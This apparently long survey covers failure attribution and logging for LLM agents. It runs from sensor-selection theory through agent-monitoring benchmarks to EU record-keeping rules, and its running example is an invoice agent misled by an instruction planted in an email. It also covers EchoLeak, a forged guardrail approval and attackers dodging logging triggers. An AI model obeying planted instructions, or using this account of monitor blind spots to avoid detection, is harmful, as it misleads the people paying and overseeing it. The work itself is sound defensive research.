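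A runnable copy of the system improved diagnosis only slightly. Changing the input of a suspected step and observing the next three steps identified the decisive step in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% from the log alone, or about seven more of the 220 failures. Accuracy in identifying the responsible component rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of a run and 52% when it was in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning mistakes often become visible only after later steps fail, a situation that Zhu and Pu create deliberately.

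Zhu and Pu ran their five models on 218 of the same traces. The models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when the content was included, and in none when it was redacted. Even with the content, they scored far below most of their results on the generated runs. Part of that gap may arise because Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of every request longer than 3,000 characters. Real failures are also messier, and their human labels are less certain.

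### The kind of cause, or only its place

Nearly all of these results are about localization, not isolation. The Halden run with an unclear request and the one with a planted instruction go wrong at the same step, so TraceElephant would probably give both the same labels, and a monitor could get a perfect score without distinguishing the two causes. Zhu and Pu's matched pairs have the same limitation because both runs in a pair contain the same type of fault.

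Zhu and Pu asked the models to classify faults as an outdated reference or a wrong one. With full logs, the models' average F1 for the two types ranged from 39.8% to 79.9%. When the decision content was missing, no model could find the origin step, but average F1 for the fault types still ranged from 40.0% to 88.1%. The fields that help a monitor identify the type of fault can therefore differ from those that help it find the step. But both types are mistakes about references, so the scores don't show which fields would distinguish an unclear request from a planted instruction.

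The work on inputs is more relevant to identifying the kind of cause. Chen and colleagues argue that recorded inputs let a monitor distinguish a component that reasoned badly from one that received missing or altered information. This would help separate a planner's mistake from a bad handoff, but they couldn't test this because they had no labels for the kind of cause. The abstention results also apply here, because the same problem arises whenever two causes leave the same record, whether they differ in kind or location.

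Zhu and Pu's check for identical records would also work for kinds of cause. An engineer could take otherwise identical runs, plant an unclear request in one, an injected instruction in another and a composition error in a third, then hide some fields and compare the remaining ones. For the payment agent, the useful evidence and its place in OpenTelemetry would be roughly as follows.

| Evidence | What it helps separate | OpenTelemetry field |
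|---|---|---|
| Full text of the request | U from I and C | input messages, opt-in |
| Text of the email and its sender | I from U and C | tool result or input messages, opt-in, if the mail tool returns the sender |
| Account the planner chose | C from U and I | output messages, opt-in, if the planner writes out the full number |
| Account each component took "1" to mean | C from U and I, and locates the handoff | none listed |
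| Text that led the planner to its choice | I from the planner's own mistake | none listed |

A developer could fill the gap in the fourth row by making each component log the full account number. The gap in the last row is harder to fill because the planner's choice can depend on everything it read, and no ordinary step in the run measures how much each text affected that choice.

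## How little can be logged while the causes stay distinguishable?

Every log field costs something, so a company will want to record as few as possible while its monitor can still tell the causes apart. Engineers face the same choice when they decide which sensors to install. In a discrete-event model, let Σ be the set of events that a sensor could detect, and c(e) the cost of observing event e. The *sensor selection problem* is to find the cheapest set of observable events, Σₒ, that keeps the system diagnosable:

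$$\min_{\Sigma_o \subseteq \Sigma}\; \sum_{e \in \Sigma_o} c(e) \quad \text{such that } L \text{ is diagnosable from } \Sigma_o$$

If every event costs the same, this means finding the smallest set.

### Five checks on the payment agent

Suppose a program turns each of the five fields proposed for the payment agent into a yes-or-no check. In the table, 1 means the check found a problem.

| Check | U: unclear request | I: injected instruction | C: composition error | Normal run |
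|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Request check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieved text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner's choice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Handoff | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the company has already complained about a payment and only one cause was present, two yes-or-no checks are enough to identify it. A gap in the request means U, a planted line in the retrieved text means I, and neither means C. One check can't distinguish three causes because it has only two possible results.

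If the monitor also has to detect the failure, it must separate four cases, which takes three checks. Two checks have only four combinations of results, so each case would need its own combination. Each check would then have to show a 1 in exactly two cases, and only the planner's choice does. Eight of the ten possible sets of three checks work.

The checks on the payee and the planner's choice show 1 under U only after someone has given the monitor the correct account. Until then, both show 0, and the three working sets without the request check can't detect U.

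Causes can also occur together. Three causes can combine in eight ways, counting the case where none occurs, so the monitor needs at least three checks. Checks on the request, the retrieved text and the handoff distinguish all eight if each reports only its own fault. The payee is less reliable, because if the planner guesses 72 and the two components also count differently, the payment component looks for an account that doesn't exist and nobody is paid.

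With a minimal set of checks, one wrong result can cause a wrong diagnosis. For example, if the set is the request check, the retrieved text and the handoff, a mail check that misses a planted line makes an attacked run look normal. Adding the payee prevents this when there is at most one cause. Any two columns of the table then differ in at least two of the four checks, so one wrong result produces a combination that matches no column, and the monitor can abstain. No set of fewer than four checks has this property.

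A small set of logged signals may also identify a cause only by elimination. If the monitor logs just the request check and the retrieved text, it reports C whenever both are 0. If the real cause was an outdated entry in the supplier database, a programmer would then look for a mismatch that doesn't exist. If the monitor also logged the handoff, three 0s after a complaint would show that none of the listed causes fits.

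### Choosing from many fields

Five checks can be combined into 32 sets, so a program can try them all. Twenty checks form about a million sets, which is still easy, but 40 form about a trillion. A *greedy* method avoids the full search. It lists the pairs of cases that the monitor must tell apart, picks the check that separates the most remaining pairs relative to the logging it requires, and repeats until no pairs are left.

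The payment table has six pairs to separate. If all checks are weighted equally, the greedy method picks the planner's choice first, because it separates four pairs and the others separate three each. For the remaining two pairs, the request check or the retrieved text separates U from I, and the payee or the handoff separates C from a normal run. The method ends with three checks, which is the minimum.

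Greedy selection works well when sensors have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection for Kalman Filtering* (2017), which is about estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, notes that researchers often use submodularity to analyse greedy methods. The payment checks also have this property. For example, the handoff separates three pairs on its own but only one more once the planner's choice is logged. For a table of this kind, submodularity limits how far the greedy method can exceed the minimum amount of logging. With 40 cases there are 780 pairs, and the chosen set requires at most seven times that minimum.

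A table gives each field one value per run. A discrete-event model also includes the order of events, and the problem is harder to solve there. *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) proves that deciding whether a set of observable events of a given size can keep a system diagnosable is NP-complete. The paired-copy test can check a proposed set quickly, but no known polynomial-time method always finds the smallest one.

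Approximate answers may be hard to find as well. *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006) concludes that polynomial-time algorithms for good approximations most likely don't exist. Its setting is control, where the observer also has to keep the system within limits, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that the same is true for diagnosis. A simple fallback is to start with every field and try removing them one at a time, beginning with those that take the most resources to log, and leave a field out only if the system stays diagnosable without it. For 20 fields this takes 20 tests. Every field in the final set is needed to keep that set diagnosable, although a different set may take fewer resources to log.

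Exact solutions may also be practical for ordinary systems, despite the worst case. In *Sensor Placement for Online Fault Diagnosis*, Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2022) describe a system in a logical language and have a solver search for sensor positions that identify every listed combination of faults. In their example, a circuit of five logic gates adds 1 and 1 and gets the carry digit wrong. Three sets of faulty gates could explain the error, but one more sensor leaves only one explanation. The method places sensors in systems of about 500 components within a few minutes. They divide larger systems into modules and solve each separately, and identical modules need solving only once. An agent with 30 similar tool connections might therefore need only one of them analyzed.

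### Logging more after a warning sign

The methods so far use a fixed set of fields chosen before the run. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) studies observers that can switch sensors on and off based on what they have seen. In the paper's example, a fault has occurred if event *a* happens and then event *b*. A fixed observer has to watch for both throughout. A dynamic observer watches only for *a* until it happens, then only for *b*. It uses half the energy because it has one sensor on at a time instead of two.

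One measure of an observer's sensor use is the average number of sensors it has on per step, in whichever long run makes that average highest. Computing this measure for a given observer takes polynomial time, as does checking that the observer can diagnose the system.

Designing the observer is much harder. Cassez and Tripakis treat it as a game with a fixed limit, k, on the delay in detecting a fault. One player chooses which events to observe. The other tries to keep a faulty run and a fault-free run looking the same until the fault is more than k events old. Any winning strategy for the first player gives a working observer. A model with 20 states, five events and a delay of five gives a game with roughly 64,000 positions, and the time to compute all the working observers can grow exponentially with the number of positions.

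*Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* covers models with clocks, in which selecting fixed sensors is PSPACE-complete. The main results are:

| Model | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Check a given set of fixed sensors | polynomial time |
| Finite automaton | Decide whether n fixed sensors can be enough | NP-complete |
| Automaton with clocks | Decide whether n fixed sensors can be enough | PSPACE-complete |
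| Finite automaton | Check a given dynamic observer | polynomial time |
| Finite automaton | Compute all dynamic observers that work within delay k | solvable in time exponential in the model's size and k, and doubly exponential in the number of events |

For an agent, a dynamic observer would keep a short log by default and a fuller one after a warning sign. In the payment agent, the sign could be a supplier lookup that returns two or more accounts. If the supplier has only one account, a request that names no account does no harm, a planted line can't redirect the money to another of the supplier's accounts, and a miscounted index causes an error. The company therefore doesn't need the fuller log for these three causes when there is only one account.

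However, the agent reads the email before it looks up the supplier, and switching on a sensor can't recover an earlier event. The observer in the example works because *b* comes after *a*. The payment agent's software would have to hold the email's text until the lookup finishes, then save or delete it. If the only warning is a complaint from the supplier, the software may have to hold everything for weeks.

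An attacker who knows the trigger can also try to avoid setting it off. The number of accounts in the company's own database is a good trigger because the sender of an email can't change it. A suspicious phrase in the email is a worse trigger because the attacker can reword it.

The company can apply the same idea when it reads a log. Suppose 90% of failures come from unclear requests. An investigator who checks the request first, and opens the email only if the request is complete, makes an average of 1.1 checks per failure instead of two. This also keeps most emails private. But the investigator will miss any line planted in an email when the request is also incomplete.

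### What the fields cost

Storage is probably the smallest drawback of logging. Suppose a run has 40 steps and the text that the model reads grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. Saving the model's full input at every step takes about 2 million tokens, or 8 megabytes at four bytes per token, and most of that is repeated text. If the software only adds text to the input, saving just the new text at each step takes 0.4 megabytes, and a program can still rebuild every input. For 10,000 runs a month, that is 4 gigabytes instead of about 80.

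Reading the log takes more resources, particularly if the monitor is a language model. Irrelevant fields can also distract the model, as they did in Zhu and Pu's tests.

The most useful fields, such as a request or an email, may contain personal data. Storing only the result of a check limits the exposure, and engineers call this kind of filter a *mask*. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) uses a definition in which the observer knows that one of two events occurred, but not which. For the payment agent, the log could record "planted line: yes" without the email's text. The table loses nothing, since it contains only the results. But without the text, nobody can repeat the mail check if it was wrong, or use the email to help explain a fault that nobody had listed.

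The log must also be protected against tampering by an agent or an intruder. A common method is to add to each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that if an entry is changed later, it no longer matches the code in the next one. This shows that an entry was altered, but not whether it was true when it was written. The codes would not show, for example, that a planted instruction had made the planner record a false reason for its choice.

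It is therefore safer for software outside the agent to write the important fields. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes logging code built into an agent from software that intercepts messages at its boundaries. A mail gateway can record the email, and a payment gateway can record the payee, without relying on the planner. A gateway isn't enough for the handoff, because it would record only "account 1".

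### What guidance and law ask developers to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends recording far more than three checks. By default, developers should keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers. They should also keep a history of software changes, which could reveal that a new version of the planner had started to count accounts differently.

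They link each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. User prompts and outside information help identify *contextual factors*, which include both unclear tasks and planted instructions. Logs from the software around the model help identify *system factors*, such as a badly built handoff. Their list includes the evidence for U, I and C, but an investigator who reported only "contextual factor" would not have separated U from I.

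One reason to log so much is that investigators seldom know the possible causes in advance. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. They can't tell from public information whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. Even then, the written reasoning may not match what produced the action.

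To protect privacy, Ezell and colleagues separate what developers should report from what they should only retain. An incident report can leave out sensitive parts of the log, as long as investigators can ask for them. They cite Anthropic's retention policy as a model, under which inputs and outputs are kept for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. This policy resembles a dynamic observer that keeps a temporary copy. They suggest longer storage for riskier uses, including agents that can make purchases. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible.

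Guidance from an international meeting of AI scientists, companies and governments in Singapore in May 2026 goes further in one respect, by recommending that developers record how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions. That record would help distinguish a planted instruction from the planner's own mistake, but ordinary logs can't supply it. The guidance also recommends that developers record the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and rejected plans, and that companies deploying agents protect their logs against tampering.

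The European Union's AI Act is much less specific. Its logging duty, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks, monitor the system's operation and follow its performance after it goes on sale. The article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, which must record the times of use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. According to *Record-keeping*, a guide to the duty, the Act doesn't specify which data other high-risk systems must record.

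The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Technical standards may eventually fill in the details, but only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, and it covers quality management. Companies that use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*.

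The logging duty probably doesn't cover an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring, sorting job applications and safety components in transport as high-risk uses, but not routine payments.

### What a record needs to support a legal finding

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a log contains enough information to answer a legal question of fact. The test applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events, not general properties such as fairness. The log must contain a *typing*, which assigns events to the relevant legal categories, and a *relation* between the events, such as where a value came from or whether an authorization was still valid. Janssen starts with a bare log of actions, times and permissions, and identifies the smallest addition needed to answer each of four questions.

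| Question | Smallest addition to the log |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The category of the data, and the type of channel or boundary |
| Could a human have intervened? | Who had the authority to intervene, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Which side each source and recipient was on, and a link from what the agent read to what it sent |
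| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The grant of authority, its scope, any withdrawal, and the relevant times |

Janssen gives the example of two agents in one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk, so a log of permissions shows nothing wrong. The barrier between the agents has failed only if information from the documents reached a message, and the log can't show that unless it links the message to the documents.

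The payment causes raise similar questions. Finding that an injected instruction was the cause would depend on whether text from an outside source determined the payee, so the record needs the type of source and a link to the decision. For an unclear request, the question is closer to one of delegated authority, whether "Pay Halden's March invoice" authorized a payment to 72. For a composition error, the record has to link the account the planner referred to with the one the payment component used.

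Janssen claims only that these additions are necessary. Without them, a record can't be used to answer the question, even if it is protected against tampering, but including them doesn't guarantee that the record is true or complete. A log of tool calls might satisfy part of the Act's recording duty without supporting the human oversight that the Act requires elsewhere.

The claim is close to true by definition, since a record can't establish an answer if it leaves out what the answer depends on. The claim also allows the typing and the relation to appear in a "functionally equivalent form", so a smaller log can be enough. For example, if the log contains both the planner's choice and the payee, a monitor doesn't need a separate entry for the handoff to work out that the handoff changed the account.

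Janssen has designed an experiment but not yet run it. Three panels of experts would answer the four questions about the same cases, with the option of replying that the record is insufficient. The first panel would get only the action log, the second would also get links between events, and the third would get the log, the links and legal categories. If the first panel answers the questions about relations as well as the third, Janssen accepts that the criterion is false or trivial in this setting.

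## How often do automated methods name the right cause?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark that measures how accurately a monitor reads the log of a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. A language model reads each log and names the agent responsible and the step with the decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

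The tasks were questions that required web searches or work with files. In 126 runs, software had assembled a new team of agents for the task. The other 58 runs used Magentic-One's fixed team.

The researchers tried three ways of using GPT-4o. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for naming the step, but its 14.2% accuracy was only slightly above the roughly 12% expected from guessing. Reading the whole log did worse than guessing at naming the step, and all three methods scored close to zero on this task for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

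The answers were more useful taken together than individually. Across the Magentic-One runs, all three methods blamed the web-browsing agent most often, as the human annotators did. A developer could have learned from this which agent to improve first, even though most of the answers about which step caused a failure were wrong.

### Late 2026: the same logs, better readers

The 14.2% figure averages results over the two kinds of system, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. Later papers usually count every run equally, and some always supply the answer. Measured that way, the original step-by-step method found the right step in about 20% of runs.

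*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached its best step accuracy, 46.7%, with GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 44.6% for the best of ten earlier methods tested with the same model. The method traces the final result back through handoffs and through numbers, identifiers and phrases that recur in several steps. A language model then reads the linked steps in detail and the rest of the run as a short outline. The best accuracy in naming the responsible agent was 69.6%, with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

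Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, look for the original error without using the correct answer. They address the common mistake of blaming a later step because it looks worse than the original error. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. Their method, SOAP, scores how unusual each step looks in a language model's internal representations, then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to when reading it.

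Simply prompting a strong model also works fairly well. For *CatchBench* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues had language models read the 126 runs by assembled teams, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45.2% of the runs. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated tests.

| Method | Runs | Right step |
|---|---|---|
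| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash, answer supplied | assembled teams | 54.8% |
| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash, answer supplied | Magentic-One | 29.3% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B, no answer | assembled teams | 47.6% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B, no answer | Magentic-One | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, one prompt | assembled teams | 45.2–50.0% |

The rows do not rank the methods, because SOAP's scores come from half of the runs, with only about 29 from Magentic-One in each test, and its developers used some labelled runs to choose its settings. All of these methods still miss the decisive step in roughly half of the easier runs and about two thirds of the harder ones.

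Long runs remain much harder. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA without access to the correct answer found the exact step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%.

### Why injected errors give higher scores

One result looks far better than these. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on labelled failures to learn which words and strings of characters mark a decisive error. On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it found the exact step in 90.9% of failures, and correctly identified the agent, step and kind of error together in 77.5%.

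The failures in Who&When Pro are artificial. Its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). On naturally occurring failures, RecordRoute, trained on each benchmark's own labels, found the faulty step in 27.1% of TraceElephant runs and 37.5% of the assembled-team runs from Who&When.

Part of the gap comes from the length of the runs. A random guess is right about 31% of the time on the artificial runs, which have about six records each, and about 9% of the time on the TraceElephant runs, which have about 27 steps. RecordRoute also had thousands of artificial failures to learn from but only 218 natural ones.

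The inserted errors may also be recognizable as insertions. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in the logs, the program still found 86.8% of the artificial errors, so it needed little of the steps' content. On agent frameworks not seen in training, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, while a rule that always named the last step scored 49.4%. A company that builds a new kind of agent should not expect accuracy near 90%.

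### AgentChaosBench: what kind of fault, and where

Who&When labels where a run went wrong but not the kind of fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested both with a benchmark called AgentChaosBench. It uses five applications of three to five agents each, including one that writes database queries and one that evaluates job candidates. They injected ten types of fault using software placed between agents and between the agents and their tools, models and guardrails. With five inputs per application, this gave 25 runs for each fault and 25 healthy runs, or 275 traces in all. They removed every marker of the injection before the test.

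The test had four Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and the much stronger DeepSeek-v4-pro read the traces, but included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. DeepSeek-v4-pro did best, naming the right type of fault in 24.8% of faulty runs. A random guess among the eleven possible answers would be right 9% of the time. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right component in 31% of the runs that had one to name, and got both right in 22%.

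The median full trace is about 108,000 tokens long, so the models read a summary with one line per operation. Each line gives the duration, the output size, the number of identical calls and a short preview of the output. DeepSeek-v4-pro could also read the full traces, but its accuracy in identifying the type of fault was slightly lower with them, at 21.6%.

The next table shows how often the right type was among a model's first three answers, out of 25 runs.

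| Injected fault | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Best of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 | 25 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 | 23 |
| Slow tool | 11 | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 10 | 10 |
| Slow reply from another agent | 7 | 13 |
| Altered tool output | 4 | 5 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 3 | 5 |
| Same call repeated | 2 | 12 |
| Forged guardrail approval | 1 | 1 |
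| Oversized text added to a model's context | 0 | 8 |

The two easy faults leave an explicit error in the trace. The 8 in the last row comes from the smallest model, which also gave that answer for many unrelated runs.

The result for repeated calls is surprising, because each of those runs contains at least three identical calls and the summary gives their count. A rule that flagged any call made at least three times would catch all 25 runs. It would need exceptions, because one trace with a different fault contained 1,591 identical calls that only checked a queue. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test a rule-based detector, but they name one as future work.

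DeepSeek-v4-pro's first choice also changed in 48% of cases when the researchers ran it again, although its overall accuracy moved by less than one percentage point.

In another test, three of the Qwen models also received a healthy run of the same input. This raised the share of runs where the largest model's first three answers included the right type by 10.7 percentage points. The gain was 55 points for oversized text and 35 for slow tools, where the model had lacked a normal size or duration for comparison. For altered outputs, all three models did worse, by 5 to 15 points. Outside a benchmark, few companies will have a healthy run of the same task that failed.

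The ten faults don't include unclear requests or planted instructions, and the closest to a composition error is a call to the wrong tool or agent. The scores therefore don't measure how well these models would distinguish the three Halden causes.

### Why a forged approval looks real

A guardrail is a check that approves or blocks a request before an agent acts on it. In this fault, the software that injects it overrides the guardrail, so the trace shows "pass" for a request the guardrail should have blocked.

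Suppose an agent asks to delete old customer records, the guardrail returns "pass", and the agent deletes them. The run is healthy if company policy allows the deletion, but the approval is a fault if the policy forbids it. The request, the verdict and the deletion are the same either way, so a monitor that doesn't know the policy can't tell the two runs apart. The models in the test usually answered that there was no fault.

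If the monitor has the policy, it can compute that the verdict should have been "block". The "pass" in the log then contradicts the description of a normally working guardrail, which is a conflict in Reiter's sense.

Having a healthy run for comparison didn't help here because, as Zhang, Li and colleagues explain, the guardrail in a healthy run also returns "pass" on a harmless input. Even the policy won't reveal a forged approval of a harmless request, because the forged verdict is the correct one. The log would need evidence that the check really ran, such as a signature from the guardrail.

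### Before, during and after a run

CatchBench tests what a monitor can catch with three amounts of evidence: the agent's configuration before a run, the part of the trace recorded so far, and the finished trace. Zhao and colleagues built it this way because a low score can result from either a record with too little information or a weak method.

Suppose the payment agent fails 100 times, half from unclear requests and half from planted instructions. One monitor can interpret emails perfectly, but its log contains neither the emails nor the requests. Another monitor's log contains both, but the monitor does not use them. Each will name the right cause about 50 times. Adding the missing text to the log would help only the first monitor, and a better language model would help only the second.

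CatchBench's pre-run task is to find tools that an agent has but doesn't need. Flagging every tool gets an F1 score of 0.601, a set of five simple rules gets 0.654, and a language model gets 0.695. So checking the configuration gives some warning, but it isn't much better than flagging every tool. This check also couldn't have prevented the Halden failures, because an agent that pays invoices needs its payment tool.

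During a run, the task is to predict failure. One model used the dependencies between steps to score the risk of failure in 376 software-repair runs. After the first quarter of the run, the probability that it scored a failed run as riskier than a successful one was 0.742, where chance is 0.5. A simple model that used only size and event counts reached 0.629, which suggests that the dependencies give an early warning.

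But failed runs in this collection tend to be shorter, and the simple model could only treat the effect of size as a straight line. When Zhao and colleagues allowed a curve, size alone reached 0.794. Adding the dependencies then changed that by 0.005, which could be due to chance.

The length of a "first quarter" depends on the run's final length, so a first quarter of ten steps implies a run of about 40. A monitor on a live run would not have that information. On 660 customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70, the level the researchers had set for a useful warning, even with the finished trace.

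Such warnings are harder to use when failures are rare. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) set a failure detector to raise a false alarm on 10% of successful runs. Only a quarter of its alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, and only 6% if 1% fail. They recommend using the detector to decide which runs a person should look at first.

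### How do researchers know the true cause?

Every score so far depends on labels that people assigned. For Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the 184 runs. Each marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, and the group discussed those until everyone agreed. This gave each run a single label, but it didn't remove the doubt about which label was right.

Labels also depend on conventions. In the customer-service failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, most agents stopped too early rather than doing something that made the task impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could confirm. For the others, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. A rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in three of the five groups of runs they tested.

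A language model that looked for an earlier root cause did much worse than this rule. When Naagarajan and Streif gave it the convention, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%. Much of its apparent error had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

In the same check on Who&When, always naming the first step is right for 15.9% of the assembled-team runs, and always naming the last is right for about 12% of the Magentic-One runs. Even with OpenAI's o1, the step-by-step method in the original 2025 paper found the right step in only 13.8% of the Magentic-One runs. The methods of late 2026 beat these rules by a wide margin.

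Fault injection avoids some of this uncertainty because the researchers know what they changed, though they may not know what effect it had. AgentChaosBench labels the fault that the software injected, whether or not it affected the final answer. Who&When Pro keeps only errors that turned a success into a failure, so its labels are closer to causes.

An injected fault can also leave a mark that natural faults lack. Zhao and colleagues required their injected faults to pass five tests, including that no trivial check could find them and that people confirmed they were real faults. The first set failed because the editing broke a regular pattern in the trace, and a simple check for that pattern found every fault. Three of the tests were undecided for the second set, and nobody had yet confirmed the faults by hand. They publish results on both sets but don't count those results as evidence about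 how well monitors work.

Their data on unneeded tools has a similar shortcut. One of the six sources always lists the tool the user needs first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names, finds all 510 unneeded tools in that source with no false alarms. A language model scored 0.990 on the same source, but because this simple rule does better, the score is little evidence of the model's judgment.

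The third way to get labels is to use agreement between models. For 661 of the 1,187 configurations in CatchBench, a tool counts as unneeded if two language models agree that it is. Either model would by definition find every tool labelled unneeded, so Zhao and colleagues tested a third. Its F1 ranged from 0.362 to 0.744 across the sources labelled this way. A low score could reflect errors by the third model or errors in the labels.

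*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make an attribution reliable, because models can share a weakness. If two models each miss 30% of planted instructions, both will miss 9% if their errors are independent, but 30% if they miss the same ones. In the second case, the models will agree about every instruction they miss.

### Is there always one right answer?

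*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* presents MP-Bench, a benchmark that doesn't require experts to agree on which steps led to a failure. Three experts separately read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

In one example, an expert thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks starting with code was acceptable, so the two blame different steps. More logging wouldn't resolve this, because nobody had set a rule for which approach the agents should try first.

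Still, the figures overstate how often a failure lacks a single decisive cause. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they might agree on the worst mistake in a run and differ only on smaller ones. The figures hide such cases because they count steps rather than runs. Some disagreements are probably also oversights, since the Magentic-One runs average 33 steps.

The paper argues that language models did badly on earlier benchmarks because they accepted only one answer. In MP-Bench, a model answers several times, and the score measures how well its ranking of steps matches the experts' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, where random answers scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs by assembled teams, where random answers scored 0.31.

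The models clearly do better than chance, but this measure gives partial credit, so it doesn't show how often they would find the one decisive step. Who&When still counts only one answer per run as correct. Scores on it have risen from about 20% to 46.7%, so its labels can't have been the only reason earlier scores were low.

Disagreement between experts does little harm if the repair is the same, as with merged kinds of fault. For example, two experts might blame neighbouring steps of the same planner. But if one blames the request and the other blames an email, the company needs to know that either could be the cause.

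### Is the record or the method the limit?

When a monitor scores badly, its developers have to decide whether to log more or to build a better monitor. They can find out in five steps:

1. **Test the labels.** Have two experts label the same runs separately, with all the evidence available. If they often disagree, a low score may reflect the question rather than the log or the monitor.
2. **Look for identical records.** Apply Zhu and Pu's check to runs with different planted causes. If the records match, a better method won't help.
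3. **Write a rule for a known fault.** If a simple rule finds the fault in the same record, the evidence is there. The repeated calls in AgentChaosBench pass this test, so the models' poor results on them are a limit of the method.
4. **Keep the record and change the method.** If the score rises, the old method was at least part of the limit, as the progress on Who&When shows.
5. **Keep the method and add a field.** If the score rises, the field probably supplied missing evidence.

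Developers learn more from a monitor's success than from its failure. If any monitor names the right cause in 70% of fairly tested runs, the record contains enough information to identify the cause at least that often. If every monitor fails, the information may still be there, because the monitors may all share the same weakness.

A monitor's accuracy is limited when different causes leave identical records. Suppose two causes are equally common, and 20% of runs have a record that is equally likely under either cause. Even the best possible monitor would be right on only half of those runs, so its overall accuracy couldn't exceed 90%. If the best existing monitor reaches 70%, a better method could add at most 20 points with the same logs, and the last 10 would require a fuller log.

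The fifth step can mislead, because a new field sometimes only makes old evidence easier to use. A comparison can also accidentally change both the record and the method. Naagarajan and Streif compared a detector that measured how unusual a run's text was with one that measured how unusual the agent model's internal activations were. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the text detector scored 0.551 and the activation detector scored 0.787. The low text score doesn't prove that the text contains too little evidence of failure, because the same detector scored 0.805 on an earlier set of runs in which GPT-4o played the customer. When the researchers changed only the model playing the customer, the score fell to 0.547, so the text detector's weakness depended partly on that model.

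## What can rerunning an agent show that its record cannot?

Two Halden runs with a vague request and a planted line can have identical records, even if the planner followed the line in one and would have picked account 72 anyway in the other. But if someone removes the line and lets the planner choose again, the first run may pay account 19 while the second still pays account 72.

A rerun can separate these cases because the model, the code and the mailbox all affect the new run, including in ways that the log didn't record. Runs that are observationally equivalent for a monitor can therefore respond differently to an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of the run.

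### Designing a system so that faults become visible

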